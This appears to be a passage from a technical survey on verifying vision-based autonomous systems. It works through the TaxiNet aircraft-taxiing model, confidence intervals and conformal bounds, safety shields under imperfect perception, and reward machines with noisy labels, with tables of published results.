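These actions would keep the plane on the taxiway if the reports were always right. As with the car, the perception model, the controller and the plane's movements together form a Markov chain, and the model checker PRISM computes the probability that the chain reaches an error state.

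### Two wrong turns

Suppose the plane is on the centre line and heading straight, so the correct action is to go straight. From the centre band, the network reports "centre" with probability 0.842, "left" with 0.010 and "right" with 0.148. The controller wrongly turns right if the report is "centre, heading left", or if it is "left" with any heading except right. This has probability

0.842 × 0.304 + 0.010 × 0.979 ≈ 0.266.

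It wrongly turns left with probability 0.121, so even from the ideal position it goes straight only 61% of the time.

The right turn takes the plane into the right-hand band and leaves it heading right. The controller should now turn left. A second right turn would take the heading past 35 degrees. From this band, the network reports "centre" with probability 0.339 and "left" with 0.001, so the second right turn has probability

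0.339 × 0.107 + 0.001 × 0.484 ≈ 0.037.

The risk of this route is 0.266 × 0.037, or about 0.0098. The mirror-image route, with two left turns, has a risk of 0.000005. The difference comes mainly from the corners of the heading table. The network classified 211 of the images in which the plane was heading right as "left", but never classified an image as "right" when the plane was heading left. Păsăreanu and colleagues suggest that the camera's position may explain why the network does better when the plane is heading left.

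Leaving the taxiway takes at least three moves. The most likely way is a right turn followed by two moves straight ahead, which carry the plane through the far-right band and off the edge. In the published model, the total probability over all routes is 0.009 for leaving the taxiway within three moves and 0.017 for turning too far. After that, the risk of one or the other settles at a little over 0.02 per move, giving a cumulative probability of about 0.58 over 40 moves.

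### Errors in offset and heading that go together

Multiplying 0.842 by 0.304 treats the errors in offset and heading as independent, and the rate of heading errors as the same wherever the plane is. Păsăreanu and colleagues acknowledge this simplification and note that a matrix over pairs of offset and heading would be more precise.

Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, built such matrices from the same Boeing images and printed part of them. Among the reports they list for planes heading straight, TaxiNet reported "centre, heading left" in 30% of cases when the plane was in the centre band and in 49% when it was in the left band. In the left band, this mistake does little harm, because the controller responds by turning right, towards the centre line. The average of 0.304 understates how often the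 mistake occurs on the left and overstates how often it occurs on the right, where it would steer the plane further out.

The effect on the final answer seems to be large. With the paired matrices, and all images pooled as in the earlier study, the published results imply a risk of at most 0.29 over 40 moves for a plane that starts centred and straight, half the 0.58 from the earlier model. The treatment of the two errors is probably the main reason for the difference, because Watson and colleagues adapted their model from the earlier one, though the two studies may differ in other details.

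### A check on the network's own activity

Păsăreanu and colleagues also tested a run-time check that discards images on which the network is likely to be wrong, meaning off by more than 1 metre or 5 degrees. They used a separate set of 5,554 images to train decision trees to recognise such cases from the activity of neurons in the network's last hidden layers. The trees yielded a list of rules, each a set of thresholds on a few neurons. One rule matched 755 of the images, and the network was wrong on all of them.

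On the main set, 9,125 of the 11,108 images (82.1%) passed the check. Accuracy was higher on these images:

| | All images | Images that pass the check |
|---|---|---|
| Offset band correct | 62.4% | 65.8% |
| Heading class correct | 70.0% | 76.0% |
| Mean offset error | 1.19 m | 1.07 m |
| Mean heading error | 7.9° | 6.4° |

The check cuts the system's risk by more than half, a larger change than the modest accuracy gains suggest, because it removes many of the errors that most affect the controller. The share of right-heading planes that the network reports as heading left drops from 10.7% to 4.8%, so the risk of the route with two right turns falls from 0.0098 to 0.0043. Over three moves, the probability of leaving the taxiway falls from 0.009 to 0.004, and the probability of turning too far falls from 0.017 to 0.008.

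When an image fails the check, the system takes another, and after ten failures in a row it aborts or switches to a fail-safe mode. In the model, each image fails with probability 0.179 regardless of the others, so the probability of ten failures in a row is about 3 × 10^(−8). If a lasting condition such as poor light determined all ten results, the probability would be 0.179. The very small abort probabilities in the paper therefore depend on the same independence assumption that caused problems for the car.

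### A confidence interval on the final probability

Every entry in the perception model is estimated from a limited number of images, so the final probability of an error is uncertain too. Păsăreanu and colleagues used the tool FACT to compute confidence intervals for this probability. FACT expresses it as a formula in the unknown entries, then uses the image counts to find intervals that contain all the entries at once with the chosen confidence. It searches these intervals for the lowest and highest values of the formula.

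Păsăreanu and colleagues computed intervals at confidence levels from 95% to 99%, but only up to a horizon of 4, which allows three moves in the model's code. Longer horizons exceeded their two-hour limit. PRISM needed less than 0.1 seconds to compute a single probability at a horizon of 30. The intervals were narrower with the run-time check than without it. The intervals for the probability of aborting did not widen steadily as the confidence level rose, and the researchers suspect this was due to numerical problems with such small probabilities.

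For the route with two right turns, a rough calculation from the counts gives a 95% interval of 0.008 to 0.011. That is narrow enough to be useful, so sampling error is not the main weakness of these figures.

The network never reported "right" for a plane heading left, but with 2,101 images the true rate could still be as high as 0.0014 at 95% confidence. At that rate, the route with two left turns would have a risk of about 0.0001, around 20 times the earlier figure. To save time, Păsăreanu and colleagues left reports that never occurred in the data out of the main confidence analysis. In the one small case they checked, including these reports barely changed the interval but took 141 seconds instead of 6.

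### An interval for every state

In *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025) use a model that, unlike the interval HMMs described earlier, gives ranges for the perception probabilities. This model is an interval Markov decision process, and PRISM computes the lowest and highest probability of satisfying the formula over all values the intervals allow.

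Their example is a car that must brake for a stationary obstacle. They divide the distance to the obstacle into bins, treat each bin as a state of the perception model, and count how often the detector finds the obstacle in each bin. They then compute a Clopper–Pearson interval, a standard confidence interval for a proportion, with coverage never below the stated level.

The model is reliable only if all the intervals are correct. With |S| states and a target confidence of 1 − α for the whole model, each interval gets a confidence of 1 − α/|S|. By Boole's inequality, the probability that at least one interval is wrong is at most |S| × α/|S| = α. Suppose the detector finds the obstacle in all 100 images in a bin. At 95% confidence, the interval for that bin runs from 0.964 to 1. With 20 bins and a target of 95% for the whole model, each bin gets a confidence of 99.75%, which widens the interval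 to 0.935 to 1.

These intervals cover only the average detection rate in each bin, but a car at the far end of a bin may have a lower rate than one at the near end. Cleaveland and colleagues therefore fit a smooth logistic regression curve to all the data and widen each interval on both sides by the amount the curve changes within the bin. If the curve falls from 0.95 to 0.90, the interval above becomes 0.885 to 1. Smaller bins need less widening but contain fewer images, so neither very small nor very large bins are ideal.

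They tested the method in the driving simulator CARLA with the object detector YOLO11. They built the model from 181,000 images collected during 500 approaches at 6 metres per second. Then they ran the braking system 500 times from 50 metres away at 20 metres per second. The car crashed in 330 runs, so the true crash probability is between 0.62 and 0.70 with 95% confidence. The table shows whether each method's range for the probability of safety was consistent with this.

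| Perception model | Agreed with the crash tests? |
|---|---|
| Single estimates, as in the car example | never |
| Confidence intervals without widening | only for small bins |
| Intervals from the logistic curve alone | not for small bins |
| Confidence intervals with widening | for every bin width |

The logistic curve alone had performed almost perfectly in an earlier test, but that test used a simulated detector whose true detection rate followed a logistic curve exactly.

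With large bins, the guarantee becomes less precise because the range of possible safety probabilities is wide. The proof also assumes that the widening covers the change within each bin, an assumption Cleaveland and colleagues leave for later theoretical study. Clopper–Pearson intervals assume independent images, but each approach supplied about 360 of them. If errors persist during an approach, the 181,000 images contain much less information than the same number of independent images would, and the intervals before widening are too narrow, although the widened intervals were wide enough in this test.

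### Bounds that hold for a whole run

Another way to handle errors that persist is to count runs instead of images. Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, divide the state space into regions and find a bound on the perception error in each. For every recorded run, they note the largest error that occurred while the system was in the region. With N runs, they sort these N values and take the one in position

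⌈(N + 1)(1 − α_i)⌉

as the region's bound, where α_i is the allowed failure probability for region i and the brackets mean rounding up. A new run from the same source is equally likely to take any place in the ranking, so its largest error stays within the bound with probability at least 1 − α_i. This technique is called conformal prediction. If the α_i add up to α, Boole's inequality again shows that all the bounds hold throughout the run with probability at least 1 − α.

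Each run contributes only one value per region, so errors within a run may depend on each other in any way. The method also needs no assumption about the shape of the error distribution. With 1,500 runs and an overall α of 0.05 divided equally among seven regions, the bound for a region that every run visits is the tenth-largest value.

In the second step, Geng and colleagues no longer use probabilities. They compute every state the system could reach if its errors stayed within the bounds. If none of these states is unsafe, the system satisfies "always safe" with probability at least 0.95. If some are unsafe, the result is inconclusive, whereas Păsăreanu and colleagues' chain always produces a number.

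Using regions makes the bounds tighter where perception is good. One of the two test systems was a simulated car that must build momentum to climb a hill and estimates its position from images. The other was a model racing car that uses a laser scanner to drive around a corner. For each system, Geng and colleagues simulated 2,000 runs to compute the bounds and 2,000 to test them. They compared their method with one whose bounds depend on the time step.

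| | Hill car: bounds by region | Hill car: bounds by time | Racing car: bounds by region | Racing car: bounds by time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total size of the reachable sets | 4.36 | 5.51 | 2.46 m² | 2.47 m² |
| Test runs within the bounds | 95.2% | 94.2% | 97.5% | 94.6% |
| Proven distance from the wall | – | – | 21.0 cm | 19.8 cm |
| Computing time (hours) | 256 | 48 | 213 | 196 |

The improvement is clear for the hill car, although the computation took five times as long. For the racing car, the sets are almost the same size, but the regional bounds covered more of the test runs.

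Geng and colleagues blurred the hill car's images and describe this as a test under distribution shift, meaning a change in the kind of images the system receives. This was a shift for the network, which had not trained on blurred images, but the runs used to compute the bounds were blurred in the same way as the runs used to test them. The experiment therefore shows that the bounds can describe a network working in poor conditions, but not that they still hold if conditions change after they are computed.

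### Bright and dark taxiways

All these methods assume that the system will operate under the conditions in which the test data were collected. Păsăreanu and colleagues state explicitly that the distribution of images must stay fixed over time and that the test images must be independent samples from it. Using more images narrows the intervals but has no effect on whether this assumption holds.

Watson and colleagues found that TaxiNet's accuracy depends heavily on lighting. They split Boeing's images into bright and dark ones. The network classified the heading correctly in 91.25% of the bright images but only 53.87% of the dark ones. When the plane was centred and heading straight, the wrong answer "centre, heading left" made up 44 of the 1,056 outputs they list for bright images and 621 of the 1,147 for dark ones.

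They built a separate perception model for each kind of light and divided the journey into scenarios of 20 moves, each with one kind of light. Two quantities describe a scenario: b(s), the probability of an error during the scenario if it starts in state s, and A(s, s'), the probability of ending in s' without an error. For one scenario followed by another, the error probabilities are

b₁ + A₁b₂,

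which adds errors in the first scenario to errors in the second after a safe first one. Once the program has computed A and b for each kind of light, which took about 80 seconds for TaxiNet, it can combine them into long journeys at little extra cost.

The table gives the highest risk of an error over 40 moves. In each column, the plane starts in the stated position with probability at least 0.9, and the remaining 0.1 goes to whichever starting positions make an error most likely.

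| Light | Start centred and straight | Start near the centre | Start far right |
|---|---|---|---|
| bright, then bright | 0.030 | 0.099 | 0.215 |
| bright, then dark | 0.323 | 0.371 | 0.452 |
| dark, then bright | 0.368 | 0.570 | 0.455 |
| dark, then dark | 0.551 | 0.694 | 0.613 |
| pooled images | 0.307 | 0.462 | 0.399 |

Most of the 0.030 comes from the few badly placed starts. For a plane that is known to start centred and straight, the table implies a risk of at most about 0.01 in bright light and at least 0.50 in the dark. A developer who had tested the system only in bright light would have underestimated the risk in the dark by a factor of about 50, and none of the intervals described above would have revealed the error. These risks were calculated from recorded images, not counted from real failures, and Watson and colleagues advise treating the absolute numbers with caution because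 their models are simplified.

The pooled row is calculated as if the light changed at random with every image, like the redrawn labels in the delivery robot's building, but the light may stay the same for the whole journey. The accuracy figures imply that about 43% of the images are bright. If 43% of journeys were bright throughout and the rest dark, the average risk would be about 0.33, close to the pooled 0.307. Pooling gets the average roughly right here, but it doesn't show that an operator could avoid most of the risk by using the system only in good light.

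When the order of bright and dark scenarios is unpredictable, Watson and colleagues look for a condition on the plane's state distribution that every scenario preserves and that keeps each scenario's risk at or below ε. The risk over k scenarios is then at most 1 − (1 − ε)^k, whatever their order. For TaxiNet they found such a condition with ε = 0.306, so the bound is 0.52 for two scenarios and 0.84 for five. In bright light alone, ε can be 0.01, and the bound for ten scenarios is below 0.10.

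### When the conditions are new

Splitting the data helps only if developers know which conditions matter and have images from each. Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) address the case where a system moves to a new environment in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*. They build an interval model from data in the old environment and compute a lower bound on the satisfaction probability, say 0.95. Then they collect a smaller set of runs in the new environment and use Bayes' rule to compute the probability that the system's error rates there all lie within the old intervals. If this probability is 0.9, there is a 90% chance that the system satisfies its specification in the new environment with probability at least 0.95.

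Peper and colleagues keep the two numbers separate because they measure different things. Wider intervals make the new environment more likely to fit the model, but they lower the guaranteed satisfaction probability. In tests on a simulated waypoint task and the hill car, the method reliably distinguished familiar environments from changed ones. Peper and colleagues did not try it on TaxiNet. Some of that network's error rates are similar in bright and dark images, but others differ sharply, such as those for a centred plane heading straight. All the rates must lie within the old intervals, so a model built only from bright images would probably fail this test in the dark. The method requires runs with known true states from the new environment before the system goes into service there, so it cannot help with conditions that first appear during operation.

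A third approach does not require an estimate of how often each kind of image occurs, such as images of dark taxiways. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) replaces the camera with a generative model, a network that draws the image for a given position and physical conditions such as lighting. A verifier then checks the controller for every combination of conditions within a chosen range. If the check succeeds, the system is safe even if the light changes in the worst possible way within that range at each step. Earlier generative models took random numbers as input, so nobody could tell which real conditions a proof covered.

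Akinwande and colleagues tested their image model on aircraft taxiing and emergency braking. In both, it reproduced unseen images more faithfully than earlier models with up to 130 times as many parameters. They ran the full verification only for braking. With an earlier image model, their procedure determined for every starting state whether the car was safe, whereas the previous best verifier could not decide 38% of them. With their own model and colour images, the procedure decided more than 80%. Taxiing remains a test problem for verification tools. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) includes a taxiing controller joined to an image generator, and the task is to check whether the controller's output stays close to a simple linear approximation.

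The result is a proof for some starting states and a counterexample for others, rather than a probability. As Akinwande and colleagues point out, it applies to the real system only as far as the image model is accurate. A perception model built from counts can be wrong because dark images are more common in service than in the test set. If a generative model never generates the glare of a low sun on a wet taxiway, the proof does not cover that case.

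## Shields that restrict an agent's actions when perception may be wrong

Before a system goes into service, the methods applied to the taxiing aircraft estimate how often it will fail. A shield instead limits risk during operation by blocking proposed actions that it cannot show to be safe enough. Any controller can propose the actions, even a neural network that is still learning, because the safety argument depends only on the shield.

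*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) describes the ordinary shield, for an agent that sees its true state and must never reach a bad one. The shield allows an action only if the agent can still avoid the bad states from every state the action may lead to, and replaces any other action with an allowed one. This keeps the agent safe and never interferes with a policy that was already safe.

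If wind can push a plane off course, hardly any action is entirely safe, so a shield that allows only entirely safe actions would block nearly everything. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018) instead blocks an action only if it is much riskier than the safest one available. This always leaves the agent some action, but it doesn't limit the total risk, because even the safest action may be dangerous.

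Heck and colleagues prove that no shield can enforce a limit on total risk without sometimes blocking acceptable policies. Suppose an agent ends up in room 1 or room 2 with equal probability, each room offers a safe action and a fatal one, and the total risk may be at most 0.5. A policy that takes the fatal action in only one of the rooms is acceptable. But a shield watching the agent in room 1 cannot observe what the agent would have done in room 2. The risk can reach 1 if the shield allows the fatal action in both rooms, and blocking it in either room interferes with an acceptable policy.

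*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* accepts this drawback and sets a fixed risk limit r. The shield allows an action if the risk of reaching an unsafe state within a few steps is at most r, assuming the best possible behaviour afterwards. Over H steps, the total risk is at most 1 − (1 − r)^H, provided the agent starts safely and always has an allowed action. For 20 steps, this bound is 0.18 with r = 0.01 and 0.88 with r = 0.1.

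The proof assumes that the shield receives the true state. Suppose TaxiNet reports that a plane heading right is heading left. The shield then blocks the left turn the plane needs, even if the agent correctly chose it, and allows a right turn that takes the plane past the heading limit.

### Filtering actions by a set of possible states

The conformal shield replaces the single reported state with a set that probably contains the true one. It builds the set by conformal prediction, the ranking method that Geng and colleagues applied to whole runs, here applied to single images. The network gives each class a probability. The developers score each calibration image, which the network has not seen in training, as 1 minus the probability that the network gave to the true class. With n images and an allowed error rate α, the threshold is again the score in position ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉. For a new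 image, the set contains every class whose score is at or below the threshold.

If the threshold is 0.9, for example, the set contains every class with a probability of at least 0.1. If the network assigns an image probabilities of 0.80 for left, 0.17 for straight and 0.03 for right, the set is {left, straight}. A less certain prediction gives a larger set.

The shield then allows an action only if the ordinary shield would allow it in every state in the set. Sometimes no action meets this condition. For example, a plane at the far right of the taxiway must turn left to stay on it if it is heading right, but if it is heading left, a further left turn takes it past the heading limit. If the set contains both states, the shield blocks every action.

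Conformal prediction guarantees that the set contains the true state with probability at least 1 − α for a new image from the same distribution as the calibration images. In the experiment, the researchers collected those images by placing a small robot at random positions on a simulated taxiway. A robot controlled by a shield visits some positions more often than others, so the guarantee does not apply to its runs. Suppose 4% of the calibration images show one particular state, and the set misses the true state in all of them. Coverage can still be 96% overall, but it drops to about 50% for a robot that spends half its time in that state.

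The paper therefore proves no safety guarantee for the conformal shield. It only states the desired guarantee, which is that with probability at least 1 − α during shielded runs, an allowed action leaves a risk of at most r, assuming perfect perception from then on. To obtain it, the paper suggests repeatedly running the shielded system in simulation and recalibrating on the new images, but leaves this for future work. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) addresses a similar problem for other controllers by bounding how far a policy update can shift the distribution.

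Even if the distributions matched, a per-image guarantee would be weak over a whole run. At 95% confidence, the allowed error rates over 20 images add up to 1, so Boole's inequality guarantees nothing. At 99.5%, they add up to 0.1. But with about 825 calibration images, as in this study, the fourth-highest score alone determines the 99.5% threshold.

Model checking of runs of up to 30 steps, with r between 0.1 and 0.3, showed that raising the confidence from 95% to 99% or 99.5% lowered the probability of failure but made the robot much more likely to get stuck. The robot completed more runs at 95% than with an ordinary shield that relied on the network's single best estimate, but fewer at the two higher levels. It never got stuck with the ordinary shield, because that shield allowed at least one action in every state.

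### Beliefs under uncertain error rates

A set of states inferred from one image contains no information from earlier images or about which states are more likely. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026) keeps both kinds of information by tracking beliefs. Its shield also accounts for uncertainty in the perception system's error rates, which developers know only from a limited number of test images.

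For each true state s and report o, counting how often the perception system reported o in test images of s gives a Clopper–Pearson interval for O(o | s), the probability of report o in state s. A POMDP with these intervals in place of exact probabilities is an interval POMDP. Dividing the allowed error 1 − λ among the intervals ensures, again by Boole's inequality, that they are all correct at once with probability at least λ. With 16 states, 16 reports, λ = 0.95 and the error divided equally, the interval for a report that never occurred in 100 images of a state still extends up to 0.088.

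Each choice of error rates within the intervals gives a different belief after the same observations, so the shield has to consider a set of beliefs. The paper's worked example has two states, which could be a safe door and a hazardous one. The belief that the door is safe starts between 0.4 and 0.6. A "clear" report has probability 0.7 to 0.9 at a safe door and 0.2 to 0.4 at a hazardous one. After "clear", the lowest possible belief that the door is safe is

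0.4 × 0.7 / (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4) ≈ 0.54,

and the highest is 0.87. If crossing requires a belief of at least 0.6, the shield blocks it. A shield that used only the midpoints of these ranges would compute 0.73 and let the agent cross.

The exact set of beliefs soon becomes too complicated to store, so Scarbro and Mangal keep only a lower and an upper bound on each state's probability. Linear programs update these bounds after every observation. A linear program cannot directly apply Bayes' rule, which multiplies two uncertain numbers and divides by a total. The method therefore replaces each product with linear inequalities that allow all its possible values, and rescales the variables to remove the division. The resulting bounds include every possible belief and some impossible ones, which can only make the shield block more actions.

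The shield uses a set C of safe states and an ordinary shield designed for an agent that sees its state. The ordinary shield allows an action in state s if the agent then stays in C with probability at least γ. Under imperfect perception, an action is admissible if every belief in the box assigns a total probability of at least β to the states where the ordinary shield allows that action.

### A guarantee with two levels

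If the intervals are correct, an admissible action has probability at least β of being one that the ordinary shield would allow, and an action that the ordinary shield allows keeps the agent in C with probability at least γ. The agent therefore stays in C for one step with probability at least βγ, and for H steps with probability at least (βγ)^H. Multiplying the one-step bounds is valid if an agent that leaves C can never return and the shield always allows at least one action.

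The intervals themselves may be wrong, because they come from a random sample of images. The full guarantee is therefore

Pr over test data [ Pr over runs (the agent stays in C for H steps) ≥ (βγ)^H ] ≥ λ.

If many teams each collected their own test images and built a shield from them, we would expect at least a fraction λ of the shields to meet the safety bound. More test images narrow the intervals, so the shield can allow more actions at the same β, but they do not change the bound.

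The bound falls quickly as the number of steps grows. Over 100 steps, it is 0.90 if βγ = 0.999, 0.37 if βγ = 0.99, and 0.006 if βγ = 0.95. The experiments used values of β up to 0.95, with γ = 1. Each row of the table compares the bound with 200 simulated runs, either of a plane with TaxiNet's measured error rates or of a robot that must cross a grid with hidden traps.

| Task | β | Steps | Proven probability of safety | Runs without a failure | Runs that got stuck |
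|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxiing | 0.90 | 20 | 0.12 | 0.75 | 0.22 |
| Taxiing | 0.95 | 20 | 0.36 | 0.66 | 0.27 |
| Traps | 0.90 | 25 | 0.07 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| Traps | 0.95 | 25 | 0.28 | 0.94 | 0.81 |

The bound is far below the measured safety because it assumes the worst admissible belief at every step and counts every action that the ordinary shield would block as a certain failure. The measured safety, however, counts stuck runs as runs without a failure. These make up most of the 0.94 in the last row, where the robot completed only about one run in seven.

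The simulations drew the error rates from inside the intervals, so they do not test what happens when the intervals are wrong. The shield allows the rates to change from step to step within their intervals, which covers mild changes in conditions but not a dark taxiway if the test images were all bright, or errors with a lasting cause that is not part of the hidden state.

Scarbro and Mangal also assume that developers know exactly how actions move the agent. Two other recent methods drop this assumption for agents that can see their state. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds a shield for a set of models learned from sampled transitions. Brorholt (2026), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, recomputes the shield as the agent explores, so the shield can start cautious and allow more actions as the estimates improve.

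### Shields that need no probabilities

An earlier shield, presented in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022), does not require estimates of error rates. It tracks only the belief support, which is the set of states the agent could be in, so it needs to know which transitions and observations are possible but not how likely they are. The shield allows an action if, from every belief support that could follow, some policy can still avoid the bad states and reach the goal with probability 1.

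If the agent only has to avoid bad states, the list of possible transitions must include every transition that can happen, but it may also include some that never do. A shield for such a task can lead the agent into a position where the shield blocks every action. Carr and colleagues prevent this by also requiring that the agent be able to reach a goal. The list must then be exact, because a route to the goal might depend on a listed transition that never happens. An agent that keeps trying every allowed action eventually reaches the goal, but the proof doesn't bound how long this takes.

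The shield was tested on six grid tasks while an agent learned by trial and error. Without the shield, the agent violated the specification in an average of 3,153 of 5,000 training episodes. With it, the agent never did. Switching the shield off abruptly after 1,000 episodes led to 1,867 violations, while phasing it out led to 27.

The shield also sped up learning in most tasks. On a grid with traps, an agent acting at random crashed after about 12 steps without the shield, but reached the goal after about 47 steps with it. The shield helped less when the agent had to escape from a faster robot. There, an agent acting at random reached the exit in 8% of runs with the shield and about 1% without it.

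A model with fifty states has about 10^15 possible belief supports, so computing the shield can be impractical. *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability* (Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu, 2025) divides a model into parts, such as the quarters of a grid, and computes a smaller shield for each. This made it possible to handle models about a hundred times larger than before.

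A more basic problem is that an unreliable classifier such as TaxiNet rarely rules out a state completely, so even very unlikely states stay in the belief support. When Scarbro and Mangal applied this design to their taxiing model, it found no winning support, so it stopped almost every run at the start.

### What caution costs

Scarbro and Mangal compared these designs using a trained neural network as the controller. When a shield blocked the network's choice, the agent took a random admissible action. A run ended as stuck if no action was admissible. For each shield with a threshold β, the table shows the value of β with the fewest failures. The "single belief" shield uses the same rule as the interval shield but treats the estimated error rates as exact.

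| Task | Shield | Failed | Stuck | Completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxiing | intervals | 25.5% | 21.5% | 53% |
| Taxiing | single belief | 35.5% | 15.5% | 49% |
| Taxiing | belief support | 9% | 91% | 0% |
| Traps | intervals | 5.5% | 80.5% | 14% |
| Traps | single belief | 16% | 52.5% | 31.5% |
| Traps | belief support | 1% | 99% | 0% |

The belief-support shield should never fail if its model includes every possible report. Some failures may have occurred because Scarbro and Mangal built its model from the observed error rates. Such a model excludes any report that never appeared in the test images, although that report could appear in the simulation.

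On the taxiway, intervals reduced failures by ten percentage points, but the single-belief shield becomes more attractive at a slightly lower threshold. At β = 0.90, the single-belief shield failed in 36% of runs, got stuck in 1% and completed 63%. In a separate test with error rates chosen to cause failures, the advantage of intervals nearly disappeared. The best interval setting failed in 27% of runs and completed 53.5%, while the best single-belief setting failed in 29.5% and completed 70%. The evidence for intervals is stronger on the grid with traps, where the robot has only three distinct observations for 50 states.

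Intervals also take much longer to compute. Updating them for the taxiing model took 83 milliseconds, compared with about 0.01 for a single belief. The linear programs were too slow to use on the two largest tasks. A faster version tracks 500 sampled beliefs instead of intervals. It ran on all four tasks, but it has no guarantee because it can miss the worst belief.

Scarbro and Mangal also tested the conformal shield, using the simulated taxiway and the network from the earlier study. The results here are for each shield at the setting with the fewest failures, and also for the conformal shield at its lowest confidence level.

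| Shield | Failed | Stuck | Completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| conformal, 95% confidence | 75% | 0% | 25% |
| conformal, 99.5% confidence | 12.5% | 85.5% | 2% |
| intervals | 32% | 46% | 22% |
| single belief | 47% | 15% | 38% |

The conformal shield never got stuck at one level and almost always got stuck at the other, and it completed few runs at either. The shields that track beliefs offer more useful compromises because they can use earlier observations to rule out some of the states that fit the latest image. However, the single-belief shield completed the most runs, and none of the four shields made the plane reliable.

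A shield that avoids every failure can also keep the agent from finishing most of its runs. In a task where a vehicle must avoid an obstacle and not run out of fuel, a shield that used only the latest observation completed 97% of runs and failed in 3%. At β = 0.90, the single-belief shield had no failures in 200 runs, but it got stuck in 84% of them. Which shield is better depends on how much worse it is to fail than to get stuck.

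Safety also depends on what the agent does when it gets stuck, which neither the conformal nor the interval design specifies. The conformal study mentions taking another reading, stopping or alerting a human operator. Stopping is reasonable on a taxiway, but a car on a motorway may be unable to stop at once safely. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) gives a robot handling a bottle a fallback controller, which takes over when the predicted risk of a spill is too high. It sets the switching threshold using past runs that ended in a spill, so that the shield accepts at most a share α of the action sequences that would cause one. This again assumes that future runs resemble past ones, and the robot is only as safe as its fallback controller.

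## Learning a task when the propositions that define its reward are uncertain

The planners and shields described so far start from a model of the world and its sensors. A reinforcement learning agent has no such model. It tries actions, receives rewards and adjusts its policy to increase them, so the designer has to turn the specification into a reward. A common way to do this is with a reward machine, a specification automaton that outputs a reward on each transition.

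*Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (Li, Chen et al., 2024) uses a mining robot as its running example. The robot must dig up at least one piece of gold and take it to a depot. The reward machine starts in "no gold yet", moves to "has gold" when the robot digs in a cell that contains gold, and gives a reward of 1 if the robot then reaches the depot. The reward for reaching the depot depends on whether the robot dug up gold earlier, which the machine's state records but the robot's position does not. Position and machine state together determine the reward, so a robot that sees both can use an ordinary learning algorithm.

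A robot digging for gold knows its position but cannot tell gold from iron pyrite, which is worthless. It only has an estimated probability that each cell contains gold. For one pyrite cell, the estimate is 0.6. If the robot digs there and assumes from the estimate that it has found gold, it will be wrong about how far the task has progressed.

### The machine's state as a hidden state

Li and colleagues prove that this learning problem is equivalent to a POMDP whose hidden state is a pair (s, u), where s is the state of the world and u is the state of the reward machine. This is the product construction used for the rover, with rewards in place of a goal set. The true labels determine how u changes and which reward the machine outputs. The agent receives these rewards during training but does not need them afterwards.

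The agent can estimate u with an abstraction model, which may be a sensor, a classifier or a large pretrained network. By a second theorem, the choice of abstraction model does not affect the best achievable behaviour, because the model's output depends only on the agent's history of actions and observations and so adds no information. The model can still make learning much easier.

A third theorem shows that also seeing the true labels cannot help an agent that already sees the full state of the world, but might help one that doesn't. For example, suppose a hidden state is 0 or 1 with equal probability and never changes, and the agent earns 1 whenever its action matches the state. Without labels it can only guess and is right half the time, but with them it knows the state after one step and is right from then on.

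The mining robot sees the full state, since only its position matters and the gold never moves. With enough training on the same map, it could learn from the rewards alone which cells are worth digging. It is uncertain about the labelling function. In the other tasks that Li and colleagues study, important facts change from one episode to the next, so training cannot reveal them in advance.

### Naive, IBU and TDM

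Li and colleagues compare three ways to infer the machine's state.

- Naive takes the likeliest value of each proposition as true and moves the machine accordingly.
- Independent Belief Updating (IBU) keeps a probability for each machine state and updates it after every step as if each reading were independent of the earlier ones.
- Temporal Dependency Modelling (TDM) predicts the machine's state directly from the whole history, usually with a recurrent neural network, which has a memory.

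In an earlier version of the work, *Noisy Symbolic Abstractions for Deep RL*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2022) call the first method Thresholding and the third Reward Machine State Modelling.

The IBU update is

b'(u') = Σ M(σ) b(u),

where M(σ) is the probability that the abstraction model gives to label σ, and the sum runs over the pairs (u, σ) for which the machine moves from u to u'. For the mining robot, this gives the following probabilities of having gold. The last column assumes that the estimates are right on average and that the contents of different cells are independent.

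| Digs | Naive | IBU | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| once in the 0.6 cell | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| three times in the 0.6 cell | 1 | 0.936 | 0.6 |
| once in a 0.3 cell | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| ten times in a 0.3 cell | 0 | 0.972 | 0.3 |
| once in each of the two cells | 1 | 0.72 | 0.72 |

IBU treats a fixed label as if it were redrawn at every dig, as the planner of Hashimoto and colleagues does, so repeated readings of one unchanged fact inflate the belief. After k digs in a cell whose label has probability 0.3 of being true, the belief is 1 − 0.7^k. Naive has the opposite weakness, because it discards the uncertainty after a single reading.

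IBU also cannot use later observations to correct its belief about earlier steps. In a counterexample from the 2024 paper, a proposition A is either true at every step or false at every step, with equal probability, and the machine moves to a final state once A holds. The first observation is uninformative, so the belief in the final state is correctly 0.5. The second shows that A is false at every step, so the belief should drop to 0. Under IBU it stays at 0.5 or higher, because no transition leads out of the final state. The monitor's exact forward computation avoids this by tracking the hidden state and the automaton's state jointly.

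Li and colleagues call a method consistent if, with some ideal abstraction model, it produces the correct belief after every history. All three methods are consistent when the agent sees the full state, but only TDM is consistent in general. This is a weak advantage, since TDM's ideal model just outputs the correct belief. The result does not show that a network can learn such a model from a realistic amount of data.

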